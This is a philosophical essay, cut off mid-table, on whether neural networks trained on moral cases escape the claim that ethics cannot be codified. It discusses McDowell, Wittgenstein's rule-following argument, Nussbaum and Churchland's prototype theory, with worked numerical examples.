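# Do neural networks escape the objection that ethics cannot be codified?

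## The claim that ethics cannot be codified, and how neural networks seem to avoid it

The uncodifiability thesis is the claim that no finite set of general rules captures what a morally competent person judges right. John McDowell's *Virtue and Reason* (1979), the best-known modern statement of the thesis, argues that however subtle the code, there will be some case where "a mechanical application of the rules would strike one as wrong". Philosophers have since used the thesis to argue against machines that make moral decisions. Computers run on rules, they argue, so if rules cannot capture morality, nobody can rely on a computer to judge well. Artificial neural networks complicate this argument because they learn from examples, without being given any moral rules.

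The philosopher Joris Graff (2024) gives an example of how a rule can fail. A care robot reminds an elderly patient to take his medicine, he refuses, and the robot must decide whether to tell his family. A programmer might give it a rule to alert the family if the patient refuses a medicine and going without it raises the risk of a lethal disease. In many homes that would be the right thing to do. But the robot would also alert the family if the patient were lucid, had weighed the side effects, and had relatives who would bully him about refusing.

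The obvious repair is to have the robot alert the family only if they show appropriate concern for the patient's health. The programmer then has to define appropriate concern, since a camera can't detect it directly. If the robot counts visits, it will alert a daughter who comes every day to control her father's life, but not a son abroad who calls every evening and could have changed his father's mind. As Graff points out, people express concern through speech, tone of voice, how often they visit and many kinds of wordless behaviour, so the repaired rule needs further rules that are no easier to write than the original.

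### What would count as a code

To codify a moral outlook is to state it as a finite set of general rules that yield verdicts when someone applies them to descriptions of cases. Graff writes the basic form of such a rule as

F1, …, Fn → A

which reads: if the situation has features F1 to Fn, do A. The features have to be types of feature, things that can occur again, because a finite list of rules must cover an unlimited number of situations. A code may also contain rules about rules. "If the person I promised has released me, ignore the rule about keeping promises" is one, and a few hundred more like it would make the code longer without turning it into something else.

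A table that listed every possible situation in full detail, with a moral verdict for each, would not count as a codification of ethics. Most philosophers accept that some such table exists in the abstract, since two situations cannot differ morally unless they also differ in some non-moral way. But according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (2016), defenders and critics of moral principles generally agree that the table's entries are not principles, because they would be full of irrelevant detail and would explain nothing.

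A moral rule can be total or contributory, and the difference matters a good deal for machines. The philosopher Marcello Guarini, who has trained neural networks on moral cases, illustrates it with "killing is wrong". As a total standard, the rule has no exceptions, so if Jack killed Jill, he did wrong, whatever the other facts are. As a contributory standard, it means only that killing counts against an act. If Jill killed Jack in self-defence, the killing counts against her act, but the self-defence counts in its favour, and the act may be permissible on balance.

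A list of contributory standards is not by itself a code, because it doesn't settle how to weigh the standards to reach a verdict. If every feature contributed a fixed amount in every case, we could add up the amounts, and the list and the arithmetic together would be a code. In the version Guarini works with, a feature always counts for an act or always counts against it, but how much it counts varies from case to case, so somebody still has to judge which features outweigh the others. It is therefore consistent to hold that ethics has true general principles and that nobody can codify it. W. D. Ross held roughly this position in 1930. He thought that certain kinds of act, such as showing gratitude, always have a claim on a person, but that no exceptionless principle settles what to do when the claims conflict.

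One reply to the claim that ethics cannot be codified is to keep adding exceptions until the rules are right. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism* gives the standard illustration: killing is wrong, except in self-defence, except where the self-defence is excessive, and so on, possibly for ever. The list may never end, but three steps cannot establish that, and a rule with four hundred exceptions is still a rule. Medical ethicists call making abstract principles more definite in this way "specification". Furlan's *Principlism, Uncodifiability, and the Problem of Specification* (2024) sets the uncodifiability thesis against the hope of a fully specified set of principles.

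The thesis needs a reason to think that nobody could ever finish the list. Graff takes one from Martha Nussbaum, who argues that some of what properly moves people is not repeatable even in principle. What a person owes a friend depends in part on their particular shared history, which is not a type of thing that could recur with somebody else. A defender of rules can reply that "give weight to shared history" is perfectly general, but it leaves open which parts of the history matter and how much, and a rule was needed to settle those questions. McDowell reaches the same conclusion from Wittgenstein's remarks on what it is to follow a rule at all. Nussbaum's reason is more persuasive for friendship than for disaster triage, where hospitals already work from checklists, and Graff allows that some impersonal parts of public life may be codifiable.

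Jonathan Dancy, the leading defender of particularism, goes further and holds that moral judgement needs no true moral principles, not even contributory ones. The argument starts from holism about reasons, the view that a feature can count in favour of one act, count against another and make no difference to a third. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism* gives the example of illegality. The fact that an act is against the law is ordinarily a reason not to do it, but it can be a reason to do it for somebody protesting against a law that intrudes on private life. If reasons can vary in this way, even "breaking the law counts against an act" fails as a general principle.

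Particularism is distinct from the uncodifiability thesis, since a person can hold that no code captures all of ethics and still keep some principles. Nussbaum does, and McDowell does not usually call himself a particularist. Holism does not by itself rule out a code either, since someone might be able to list the conditions under which an act's illegality counts for it instead of against it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that Kant arguably thought of happiness in this way, as counting in favour of an act when the moral law permits the pursuit of it and otherwise counting for nothing. The threat to a rule-driven machine comes from uncodifiability, and it would remain even if Dancy were wrong about principles.

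### The objection to machines

In 2015 the philosophers Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser brought the thesis to bear on autonomous weapons, meaning weapons that select and attack targets without a human in control. Their argument is short. A weapon could exercise moral judgement only if moral judgement were codifiable; moral judgement is not codifiable; so no such weapon can exercise it. They wanted an objection that better engineering could not remove, and they thought they had one. If the two premises are true, they hold for every future machine as well as for present ones. (They did not conclude that nobody may ever use such a weapon. Other considerations could outweigh the objection, for instance if the weapons made far fewer mistakes than soldiers do.)

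They concentrated on defending the premise about ethics, drawing on John Stuart Mill as well as McDowell and Dancy. Mill believed in a single supreme principle of morality, but he also wrote that nobody can frame rules of conduct that require no exceptions. They wrote much less about the premise concerning machines. For that they relied on Hubert Dreyfus, a long-standing critic of artificial intelligence, who held that a list of separate instructions could never reproduce the tacit knowledge behind human decisions. This premise is vulnerable because, although every computer follows instructions, those instructions need not be about right and wrong.

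In *Ethical Machines?*, Ariela Tubert (2018) presents a dilemma that takes learning machines into account. Either people codify ethics as a set of rules and program them in, or they let machines learn ethics as children do and tolerate moral mistakes along the way. Neither option is attractive. Philosophers have tried to codify ethics at least since Hobbes in the seventeenth century and, in Tubert's judgement, are not even close. A child who is learning ethics finds out that lying is wrong, and later that a lie may be the best option when a life depends on it. It is hard to see how a child could learn this without being free to choose badly. People tolerate such mistakes from children but not from machines. Microsoft took its chatbot Tay offline after it picked up racist abuse from users, whereas people who post the same things often keep their accounts.

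Tubert's objection to rules is that nobody has come close to codifying ethics. This is weaker than the thesis that ethics cannot be codified, because a later philosopher might succeed. Tubert's objection to learning concerns what people will tolerate and who is responsible for the damage. It leaves open that a machine might learn to judge well without a code, which is the possibility Purves, Jenkins and Strawser needed to rule out.

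### How a small network learns

An artificial neural network is a set of simple units joined by connections, each of which has a number called its weight. Guarini built a small one to classify moral cases. It has 8 input units, 24 hidden units and one output unit, plus extra units that serve as working memory so it can process a case phrase by phrase. The input units receive each phrase ("Jill", "kills", a motive, a consequence) as a string of numbers. An output of 1 means "permissible" and −1 means "impermissible".

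Leave the memory aside and the calculation has two steps. Every hidden unit multiplies each input by the weight on the connection from it, adds up the results, and passes the sum through a fixed curve that keeps the answer within bounds. For hidden unit j, with inputs x1 to x8 and weights wj1 to wj8,

hj = f(wj1·x1 + wj2·x2 + … + wj8·x8)

The output unit then does the same with the 24 hidden values and its own weights v1 to v24:

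y = f(v1·h1 + v2·h2 + … + v24·h24)

Together, the 24 hidden values are the network's internal representation of the case. None of them has to correspond to anything a person would recognise, such as cruelty or consent.

The weights are usually random at first, and the verdicts worthless. During training, the trainer presents a case along with the output it ought to produce. The program measures the error and moves every weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced it. In a made-up example that ignores the curve f, the output unit is connected to only two hidden units, with values 0.5 and −0.2, by weights of 0.4 and 0.3. The output is 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.3 × (−0.2) = 0.14. The trainer wanted −1, so the error is −1 − 0.14 = −1.14. The program changes each weight by a small step size, say 0.1, times the error, times the hidden value on that connection. The weight of 0.4 falls to 0.343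 and the weight of 0.3 rises to about 0.323. The same case now gives an output of about 0.107, which is slightly nearer to −1, and the program repeats the step many times over all the training cases. It corrects the weights between input and hidden units by the same reasoning, using a little calculus to work backwards through the curve.

Good results on the training cases prove little, because a network with enough weights can memorise the answer to each one. The trainer therefore tests the network on other cases, whose answers were not used in training. In one set of simulations, Guarini used 59 cases for training and 267 for testing.

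The two formulas and the procedure for changing the weights are rules, but as Guarini observes, they are not moral rules. They mention inputs, errors and step sizes, not killing or promises, and the same procedure could train a network to sort chest X-rays. The moral content comes from the target outputs, which are verdicts on single cases.

### The escape

Learning alone is not enough to get a machine past the objection. GenEth, a program by Michael and Susan Leigh Anderson, learns from examples, but what it learns is a set of rules over a fixed list of duties, and Graff rightly counts it among the systems that the uncodifiability thesis still catches. Networks look different because they can build their own features out of raw input, and because they spread what they have learned over many units at once where a rule-set would state it condition by condition. Dancy had suggested as early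 as 1999 that networks might show how someone could learn right from wrong without principles. Put as an argument, the escape runs:

1. The objection from uncodifiability defeats a system only if the system reaches its verdicts by applying moral rules.
2. A trained neural network does not apply moral rules.
3. So the objection does not defeat trained neural networks.

The argument is valid, but its conclusion is modest, because a network that had learned nothing but abuse would escape the objection as fully as a wise one. If the argument is sound, it removes a supposed proof that no machine could judge well, and we would not need to settle whether ethics can be codified before building such a machine.

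Premise 2 looks less secure once training stops. The weights are then a finite list of numbers that, together with the two formulas, assign a verdict to every case that anyone can encode. This is at least something like a code, though no one could read it or reason from it. Whether McDowell ruled out this kind of code depends on which of several meanings "code" has.

The other challenge would apply even if the weights did not count as a code. Training measures error only on cases for which a trainer has supplied an answer. Two networks could agree on all 59 training cases and disagree on the next one, and those 59 cases need not determine which network is right. The trainer can look up the answer to a test case because somebody has already decided it, but there is no answer to look up for a case that nobody has judged. Graff's argument is about these unjudged cases. Graff argues that people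 can go on from examples in the same way only because they share a form of life, a background of common reactions and practices, and that networks lack this background.

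## McDowell's argument from rule-following

McDowell gives one paragraph of *Virtue and Reason* to the claim that nobody can codify ethics, and several pages to why philosophers find the claim hard to accept. Those pages draw on Ludwig Wittgenstein's discussion in *Philosophical Investigations* of what it is to follow a rule. McDowell's aim there is to remove a reason for thinking that there must be a moral code, which is a more modest aim than proving that there isn't one.

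### What a kind person knows

McDowell begins with kindness. A kind person reliably behaves kindly when the situation requires it, and does so because they notice the requirement, whereas a lioness defends her cubs out of blind instinct. A reliable ability to notice how things are gives a person knowledge, so McDowell describes virtue as a sensitivity to requirements, "a sort of perceptual capacity".

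The sensitivity has to cover more than feelings. Suppose Anna will be upset if a plan goes ahead, but Ben has a right to have it go ahead. Someone who responded only to feelings would give in to Anna and do wrong. So to be reliably kind, a person must also notice rights and be able to tell when they are what matters. By the same reasoning, nobody can fully have one virtue without having the rest. McDowell concludes that virtue is a single complex sensitivity, and that we use words like "kindness" and "fairness" only to sort the things people do when they exercise it.

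McDowell also denies that a virtuous person decides by weighing reasons against each other. When courage requires someone to face a danger, the courageous person sees the danger as no reason at all to run away, rather than as a reason that is outweighed. The size of the danger still matters earlier, because it bears on whether courage requires facing it. A table of fixed weights would therefore misdescribe how a virtuous person thinks, even if all its verdicts were right.

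If virtue is knowledge, one traditional way to state what the virtuous person knows is a practical syllogism, in which a general premise about how to behave and a particular premise about the situation entail a conclusion about what to do. McDowell considers someone who misses a pleasant party to comfort a friend in trouble. The person's concern for friends and the fact that this friend is in trouble explain the action well enough, but they would also explain it if the person had thought they ought to be doing something else. To see why this concern took priority on this occasion, we need the person's whole conception of how to live. If that conception ranked concerns for every type of situation, we could write the ranking down as the general premise. McDowell denies that anyone could lay down such rankings in advance.

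McDowell gives only brief direct support for his claim that ethics cannot be codified. He cites Aristotle's remark that generalisations about conduct hold only for the most part, and says that codification should look implausible to "an unprejudiced eye". He adds that when a rule gives a verdict that strikes its author as wrong, she need not have changed her mind, because no formula had captured her view in the first place.

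### The prejudice about rationality

Ball, Helliwell and Rossi (2025), in *Can Machines Act Ethically?*, set out the line of thought that McDowell opposes. Slightly expanded, it runs:

1. Acting morally is a way of acting rationally.
2. Acting rationally means acting consistently, and so going on doing the same thing in whatever sense of "same" is relevant.
3. A person can go on doing the same thing only under the guidance of a general rule that somebody could state.
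4. So a general rule that somebody could state guides anyone who acts morally.

McDowell accepts 1 and 2. He thinks a moral outlook is a specific view of what reasons people have, which includes a specific view of what counts as treating cases alike. He rejects 3, which he calls a prejudice. If 3 is false, someone can judge consistently without a code, and the lack of a code is no sign that their judgements are arbitrary. To attack 3, he picks the example that seems to favour it most, in which there is a rule and everybody can state it.

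### Going on after 1000

In an example from Wittgenstein, a teacher tells a pupil to add 2. The pupil writes 2, 4, 6, 8 and so on up to 1000, then continues with 1004, 1008, 1012. When the teacher objects, the pupil says he went on in the same way as before. What makes 1002 correct and 1004 wrong?

The pupil's earlier steps cannot settle it. They fit the function

f(n) = n + 2 for every n

and they fit this one equally well:

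g(n) = n + 2 if n is less than 1000, and n + 4 if n is 1000 or more.

Both functions give 1000 as the successor of 998 and first differ at the next step. However far the pupil gets, other functions of this kind will match everything he has written so far and diverge later.

The teacher can point out that 1004 is 4 more than 1000, but the pupil says that he is adding 2, and if he takes "add 2" to require 1004 after 1000, repeating the instruction won't change his mind. The teacher might add the rule that he must do to each number exactly what he did to the one before. The pupil replies that he has, because to him writing 1004 after 1000 is the same as writing 1000 after 998. The teacher might explain that the last digits must run 2, 4, 6, 8, 0. But the pupil learned to use that explanation from a limited number of examples too, and he may take it to require something different beyond 1000.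 Each new rule explains how to apply the previous one, but the pupil still has to apply the new one, and no rule includes all its own applications.

McDowell also rejects the picture of the pupil's understanding of "add 2" as a psychological mechanism that produces the right number every time unless he is tired or distracted. He argues that nothing we observe could show that the mechanism exists. Whatever the pupil says or does accompanies only a finite stretch of the series and is compatible with his going wrong later. If he did go wrong, we would have to conclude that the mechanism had never been guiding him. Our only evidence for the mechanism is therefore the evidence we already had for expecting him to write 1002. The mechanism adds nothing to that evidence, which is why McDowell calls it "an idle intervening step".

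Introspection does not help either. The pupil who is going to write 1004 could have sincerely said beforehand that he knew in his own case that he would not go astray, and when he writes it, he will think that everyone else has gone astray.

In a concession that matters for neural networks, McDowell grants that a scientist who understood the pupil's brain might have good grounds for predicting 1002 from a physiological mechanism. But suppose the pupil writes 1002, 1004, 1006 and feels cut off from what he is doing. It no longer strikes him as going on in the same way, and sheer habit seems to him to have taken over from his reason. We ordinarily expect people to see 1002 as the next step as well as to write it. The scientist has predicted the numbers correctly but missed that the pupil no longer sees them this way.

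### The "whirl of organism"

McDowell quotes the philosopher Stanley Cavell to explain what our confidence does rest on. Cavell says that we learn a word in some contexts, and other people then expect us to carry it over into new ones. Nothing ensures that we will all do this in the same way, neither a grasp of universals nor a grasp of "books of rules". On the whole we do, because we share interests and feelings, a sense of humour, and a sense of what is outrageous, what is similar to what, what is a rebuke and what is forgiveness. Cavell calls all this a "whirl of organism", and thinks it is what Wittgenstein meant by forms of life. Human speech and community, he writes, rest on "nothing more, but nothing less, than this".

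Cavell finds it terrifying to think that only shared reactions keep us in agreement, and McDowell describes the terror as vertigo. It can then seem that 1002 is just the number most of us happen to write after 1000. To get rid of the feeling, people imagine that the correct steps are already laid out like rails, whatever human beings do, and that a mechanism in the mind keeps us on them. McDowell calls this picture "a consoling myth".

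McDowell holds that after 1000, 1002 is correct, not merely popular, and 1004 is a mistake. Anyone who has learned to add can see this and derive it from the rule. But he gives up hope of justifying it to somebody who shared none of our reactions. Such a person could not follow the derivation, because following it means seeing each line as an application of the rule. McDowell's position differs from that of the sceptic whom Saul Kripke later found in the same passages of Wittgenstein. That sceptic denies that there is any fact about which rule a person means. In *The Fragility of Goodness* (2001), Martha Nussbaum finds a related view of correctness in Aristotle. On her reading, his standard of correct choice is a human being with practical wisdom, who judges from long experience of human life without trying to stand outside it.

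In a footnote, McDowell limits his defence to correctness within a framework, such as whether a pupil has gone on correctly in arithmetic or whether a child has really taken on a particular moral outlook. He leaves open whether the outlook itself is the right one. He has to leave this open because slave traders can also share a sense of which cases are alike.

### Hard cases

The idea that people can see the correct step is easier to defend in arithmetic, where hardly anyone disagrees, than in ethics. Two nurses might agree on every fact about an elderly man who refuses his medicine, yet disagree about whether telling his daughter would be a betrayal or ordinary openness within a family. When they run out of arguments, one of them says that the other simply isn't seeing it.

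If consistency required a rule that someone could state, there would be two ways to understand this remark. The nurse might have a formula for betrayal that she hasn't yet put into words. Once she did, her case would become a deduction, and if her colleague rejected its premise, they would only mean different things by "betrayal". Or she might have no such formula, in which case nothing would make her right, and using the word "betrayal" here would be a decision about how to talk.

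McDowell rejects both options. The dilemma assumes that a judgement supported only by an appreciation of the particular case cannot really be a matter of going on as before. But extending a number series also depends on people's shared sense of what is similar to what. We notice this dependence in ethics because people's reactions there agree only in part. McDowell grants that the absence of hard cases is a significant fact about mathematics, but he denies that it makes mathematics independent of shared reactions.

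McDowell also doesn't think discussion has to stop at "Don't you see?" The nurse can describe the case again to bring out something her colleague overlooked, or she can discuss the point of having a concept of betrayal at all. These are real reasons, though they don't compel agreement as a proof does. In another footnote, McDowell writes that if such discussion leads somebody to recommend a universal formula, the formula will contain terms that give rise to hard cases of their own. Graff's programmer had this problem with the term "appropriate concern".

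### How much the argument establishes

Readers might take any of three conclusions from *Virtue and Reason*:

- No adequate moral code exists.
- We have no good reason to expect that one exists.
- Even an adequate code would not explain why its verdicts are correct.

McDowell argues that if consistent judgement doesn't require a statable rule, we have no reason to expect a moral code just because moral judgement is rational. He also uses the example of continuing a number series to argue that even a perfect rule has correct applications only for people who already largely agree about what counts as applying it.

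The number series cannot show that no moral code exists, because "add 2" is itself an adequate code for the series. McDowell says outright that we may explain each step as a deduction from the rule. If Wittgenstein's discussion ruled out codes, it would rule out that one. McDowell certainly believes that there is no adequate moral code, but he rests this on Aristotle, on what an unprejudiced eye would see, and on the remark that every formula brings hard cases with it. The remark about hard cases is the most useful of these, since it explains why adding more rules might never finish the job. It is still an assertion about every formula that anyone might propose. (In a later paper, *Non-Cognitivism and Rule-Following*, he adds the shapelessness of moral concepts, the claim that the acts falling under them have nothing in common that can be stated in non-moral terms.)

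Purves, Jenkins and Strawser's objection to autonomous weapons needed the claim that no adequate code exists. Having no reason to expect a code justifies only pessimism about writing one. The claim that a code could not explain why its verdicts are correct, if true, also applies to every pocket calculator. A calculator takes no part in the "whirl of organism", yet people can rely on one to calculate their taxes because people who know arithmetic have settled what it should display and can check that it does.

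### Nussbaum's argument from uniqueness

Nussbaum's argument from friendship, which doesn't rely on Wittgenstein, supports the claim that no adequate code exists. In the passage that Graff quotes, Nussbaum grants that a friend is partly a set of character traits that other people could have too. But the shared history and the family relationships are "not even in principle repeatable", so no general rule can capture them. Nussbaum sees judging well as a skill, like playing jazz.

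Chappell's *Virtues and rules* provides the basis for a reply. If a person's circumstances give her a reason to act, exactly similar circumstances give an exactly similar person the same reason. Every reason can therefore be turned into a general rule, however particular it looks. If two friends and their history were exactly duplicated, the duplicates would presumably owe each other what the originals do. Nussbaum could answer that nobody would accept a duplicate in exchange for a friend. But a perfectly general rule can allow for that by requiring each person to be loyal to their own friend and not to the friend's double.

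So "not even in principle" looks too strong, at least for the history. But this does little to help codification, because a rule whose condition describes one entire friendship in full detail will in practice apply only once. A collection of such rules is just the table of all possible situations again, rather than a code. Chappell says that the dispute between particularists and their opponents now becomes one of degree, about how fine-grained the rules are. That degree is decisive for a programmer, who has to write a finite list.

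The fact that no two friendships are alike doesn't show that friendship is uncodifiable. No two comets follow exactly the same path, yet Newton's short law of gravitation describes them all very well using only masses and distances. Nussbaum's argument needs a further premise, that friendship can't be codified using a similarly short list of features. That premise is plausible, but the evidence for it has to come from experience of friendship.

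### Are rules always mechanical?

McDowell's best-known sentence is about what happens when someone applies a moral code mechanically. Chappell regards the complaint about "mechanical" rules as a rhetorical habit of virtue ethicists, who like to picture anyone with moral rules as a grim, robotic puritan. Rules may be absolute or hold only other things being equal, and they may be as specific as "don't throw your drinks over people" or as vague as "be fair". Someone may use a rule to decide what to do, or the rule may only explain afterwards why the act was right. The charge of being mechanical fits only a narrow range of cases, such as the man who insists on paying a library fine that nobody minds about. Even in that range, the charge can be mistaken. The Roman general Regulus swore to the Carthaginians that he would return if he failed to persuade the Senate to accept their treaty. He kept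 his oath knowing that they would torture him to death, and most commentators have admired him for it.

Wallace (1991), in *Virtue, Reason, and Principle*, makes a similar complaint on behalf of Kant. Kant's categorical imperative tests the maxim, or principle, on which a person proposes to act. Identifying one's maxim is not mechanical. Even if the test shows that one ought to be helpful, working out what would actually help particular people in a particular place takes judgement and imagination.

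This seems right as a defence of Kant, but it doesn't help someone who wants to program a machine, because a principle that needs judgement to apply is not a code. "Mechanical application" is also an accurate description of what a rule-driven computer does, rather than a caricature, so its programmer can't just tell it to "be fair". The programmer has to supply rules from the narrow class that Chappell identifies, which are specific in content and used in making the decision.

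One of Chappell's distinctions raises a problem for McDowell's argument. A rule can explain why an act was right even if the agent never thought of the rule. Even if virtuous people simply see what to do, some rule may still fit what they do, just as English has a grammar although most speakers can't state it. McDowell's account of virtue as a kind of perception concerns how people arrive at their judgements, so it cannot by itself show that nobody could codify those judgements.

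Wallace also considers a more charitable reading, on which McDowell doubts that general principles could ever determine all our particular duties. Wallace finds that McDowell gives no reason to accept this, and suspects that the phrase "conception of how to live" makes it look more plausible than it is. Nobody expects a principle to capture everything that makes a life worth living. Kant's principles only limit how people may pursue whatever they value, and those limits might be codifiable.

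Jeremy Reid's *Virtue, Rule-Following, and Absolute Prohibitions* shows how far limits of this kind might go. Reid's list of things a virtuous person never does runs from jumping queues and plagiarism to torture and genocide. An act belongs on the list if we are justified in condemning it before asking why the person did it. We condemn child abuse without waiting to hear the abuser's reasons, but we do want to know why forty people died in a village in wartime. Yet Reid accepts that some right actions are "irreducibly particular", meaning that no rule explains why they are right. A machine that obeyed this partial code would avoid a number of terrible acts, provided it could recognise them, but the code would not settle whether it should telephone the patient's daughter.

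### Correctness where people disagree

Wallace then asks what good judgement could be if it isn't the application of principles. Wallace's best model is the wine connoisseur, who has no general formula for good wine but can say what makes each bottle good or bad. Likewise, a driver who stops to push a stranger's car out of a snowbank, but drives on when a badly injured friend is in the back seat, should be able to say how the two occasions differ. But we trust connoisseurs because they mostly agree, and if they didn't, we would doubt that they were detecting anything. Wallace thinks that people in modern societies disagree too much about what virtue requires for the model to work. McDowell could limit the model to smaller communities whose members do agree, but then virtue begins to look like a taste for twelve-tone music, which nobody outside the group is obliged to share.

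McDowell has a partial answer. He expects hard cases, and he thinks they should make people humble, since ethical reality is very difficult to see clearly and selfish fantasy distorts our view of it. But this assumes there is an ethical reality to see. In arithmetic, we can appeal to the shared practice of adding to say that a pupil who writes 1004 after 1000 when told to add 2 is wrong. When two decent people with the same upbringing reach opposite verdicts, McDowell's account allows that one of them is right, but the only way it offers to find out which is to argue further and look at the case again. He would not regard that as a defect, though anyone who has to check a machine's verdicts might.

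### Mechanisms without moral rules

McDowell directs his argument at mechanisms as well as rules, so a neural network is not exempt just because it contains no moral rules. He rejects the idea that anything inside a person, whether a formula or a mechanism, could guarantee the correct continuation independently of shared reactions.

Unlike the mental mechanism McDowell had in mind, a trained network's weights don't have to be inferred. An engineer can print them out and calculate what the network will do, just as a scientist who understood the pupil's brain could predict what the pupil would write. But the prediction leaves open whether the output is correct. A network whose weights compute a function that gives 1004 after 1000 has not malfunctioned. Calling 1004 a mistake requires the standard of adding 2, which comes from people who can add.

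If McDowell is right, inspecting a network's weights could show that it judges well only if the inspector also relied on their own moral judgement. It doesn't follow that the network judges badly. A virtuous person's brain is also a physical mechanism, and nothing in McDowell's argument implies that this prevents the person from judging well.

Part of the argument is encouraging for those who hope to teach a machine by example. McDowell points out that a human pupil is taught with only a few instances and some talk about why that was the thing to do. If we suppose that the pupil acquires a universal formula, we must explain how anyone could guess it from so little. McDowell prefers to say that, given a common human nature and shared forms of life, this kind of teaching can alter and enrich a person's sensitivity to similarities between situations, so the pupil has no formula to guess. He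 calls it a remarkable fact that teaching can do this, and he does not say how a brain could manage it.

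## Moral knowledge as learned prototypes: Churchland and Clark

McDowell left open how a brain could learn moral judgement from examples. The philosopher Paul Churchland (1998) proposes an explanation based on neural networks. He thinks that morally competent people have learned skills for recognising social situations and responding to them, and that the brain stores these skills in the strengths of the connections between its neurons rather than as moral rules. Andy Clark, another philosopher who works on neural networks, accepts most of this but thinks Churchland underrates how much people's moral skills owe to language.

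### From patterns of activity to prototypes

On Churchland's theory, a group of neurons represents a situation by how active each neuron is at a given moment. He compares the neurons to the pixels of a television screen, which stay in place while their brightness changes to form one picture after another. If the group contains 80 neurons, their activity levels form a list of 80 numbers, which specifies one point in a space with 80 dimensions. Situations that produce similar patterns of activity lie close together in this space.

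In *Rules*, Churchland explains how this works using a simplified network that recognises emotions. Its 4,096 input units together hold an image of a face. It also has 80 middle units and five output units, one for each emotion. Every input unit connects to every middle unit, making 327,680 connections, each of which strengthens or weakens the signal it carries. With the right strengths, the connections pick up the shape of the mouth and eyebrows and ignore almost everything else. Different people's happy faces then produce similar patterns in the middle units.

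The network gets the right strengths through training, as Guarini's did, and the space of possible patterns gradually divides into regions. Churchland describes a network that learned from photographs to tell faces from other things, men from women, and a handful of named people from one another. Its space developed a region for faces, with one part for male faces and another for female faces, and a small area within those parts for each named person. The prototype of a category is the central point of its region. It reflects what is typical of the training examples and need not match any one of them.

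Churchland suggests that growing up organizes some part of a child's brain in the same way. One region of the space comes to represent morally significant acts and divides into bad and praiseworthy ones. The region for bad acts divides again into lying, cheating, stealing, tormenting and so on, with similar vices close together. He rightly labels his diagram of this space "conjectural", because he is extrapolating to morality from the face network, where training produced such a structure for photographs.

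On this view, to perceive an act as theft is to have a pattern of brain activity close enough to the prototype of theft. Churchland's example is an eight-year-old at school who sees Johnny slip a banana out of the lunch bag next to Michael. Her brain activates the theft prototype within a second, and the prototype fills in much that she hasn't seen, including that the banana is Michael's, that he will be upset, and that a noisy quarrel is coming. She tells Johnny off. She may be wrong, because Michael may have stolen the banana from Johnny earlier that morning. If she finds this out, her brain activity shifts to a different prototype and she suddenly sees the whole episode differently, as people often do when they learn more.

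The theory also explains some failures of moral learning. A network trained on a narrow or lopsided set of examples divides up its space badly, and a child who has seen only a few kinds of family or quarrel may do the same. Churchland adds that learners often have to master simple distinctions before subtle ones. A one-year-old can tell sadness from happiness and little else, and most people take years to learn to hear evasion in somebody's voice.

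### A worked example

Suppose we score acts from 0 to 1 on how much harm they do and on how fully the people affected consent. A learner has seen three permissible acts, scored (0.1, 0.9), (0.2, 1.0) and (0.3, 0.8), and three wrong ones, scored (0.8, 0.1), (0.9, 0.2) and (1.0, 0.0). Averaging each group gives a permissible prototype at (0.2, 0.9) and a wrong prototype at (0.9, 0.1).

The new case is a boxing match. It will do a fair amount of harm, and one of the boxers has agreed to it under some pressure from his manager, so we score it (0.6, 0.7). To find the squared distance from the match to a prototype, we square the difference in harm, square the difference in consent, and add the two:

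Permissible: (0.6 − 0.2)² + (0.7 − 0.9)² = 0.16 + 0.04 = 0.20

Wrong: (0.6 − 0.9)² + (0.7 − 0.1)² = 0.09 + 0.36 = 0.45

The case is closer to the permissible prototype, so the learner classes it as permissible without consulting a rule about harm or consent. Somebody could still work out the boundary between the two regions and state it as a rule.

The example leaves out most of what makes the task hard, because it supplies the scores for harm and consent. A brain has to start from light and sound and derive something that plays the same role as those scores. On Churchland's theory, successive layers of neurons do this in spaces with a vast number of dimensions, none of them labeled.

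### Disagreement as competition between prototypes

Suppose a reporter discovers that the boxer owes the promoter money and doesn't dare refuse the fight. She lowers the score for consent to 0.4. The squared distances become 0.41 and 0.18, and the match now counts as wrong. Two people with the same prototypes can therefore disagree because one knows something the other doesn't, and telling the other person about the debt may settle the disagreement.

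Other disagreements are deeper because people measure similarity differently. A colleague's upbringing, for example, might have made differences in harm count for five times as much as differences in consent. With the original scores, his squared distances would then be 5 × 0.16 + 0.04 = 0.84 to the permissible prototype and 5 × 0.09 + 0.36 = 0.81 to the wrong one, so he would think the match was wrong before he heard about any debt. He and the reporter would still agree about the facts and the typical cases. Churchland allows for people whose spaces differ even more, and says that they find it hard to communicate at all.

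Churchland therefore thinks that people in a moral argument mostly take turns pointing out features of the case, each hoping to move the other's pattern of activity towards a favoured prototype. Philosophers often present moral argument instead as deduction, in which both sides accept some premises and one side shows what follows. Churchland's main example is abortion. He thinks the dispute depends on whether an early fetus is more like a person or more like a "mindless clutch of cells", even though the two sides cite rules about an innocent person's right to life and a woman's right to control her own body.

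Churchland's account of how people argue is often accurate, but it is less accurate about abortion. In *A Defense of Abortion* (1971), Judith Jarvis Thomson assumed for the sake of argument that the fetus is a person and still defended abortion in many cases. She asked readers to imagine waking up connected to a famous violinist who will die unless he can use their kidneys for nine months. Her method fits Churchland's theory well, since she offers a new case and asks whether pregnancy resembles it. But her readers are working out what one person owes another, rather than how to classify the fetus, and they may well use general claims about rights to do it.

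### Comparing one brain with another

To say that two people share a prototype, we must be able to compare the spaces in their brains. In *Holism* (1992) and later papers, Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore argued that Churchland had given no way to do so. If each dimension of the space is the activity of one neuron, then no two people have the same dimensions, or even the same number of them. It then makes no sense to ask whether Anna's prototype of theft is in the same place as Ben's. Labeling the dimensions by what they measure, as the boxing example does, would require us to know already that Anna and Ben mean the same thing by "harm", and sameness of meaning is what the theory was supposed to explain.

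Aarre Laakso and Garrison Cottrell answered in *Content and Cluster Analysis* (2000) that we should compare distances instead of positions. Here is a made-up illustration. Network A has two hidden units and represents a theft as (0.9, 0.1), a fraud as (0.9, 0.3) and a gift as (0.1, 0.1). Network B has three, and represents the same acts as (0.5, 0.2, 0.7), (0.5, 0.3, 0.7) and (0.5, 0.2, 0.3). Nobody could match up these coordinates, but the distances between the acts are easy to compare:

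| Pair of acts | Distance in A | Distance in B |
|---|---|---|
| Theft and fraud | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Theft and gift | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| Fraud and gift | 0.82 | 0.41 |

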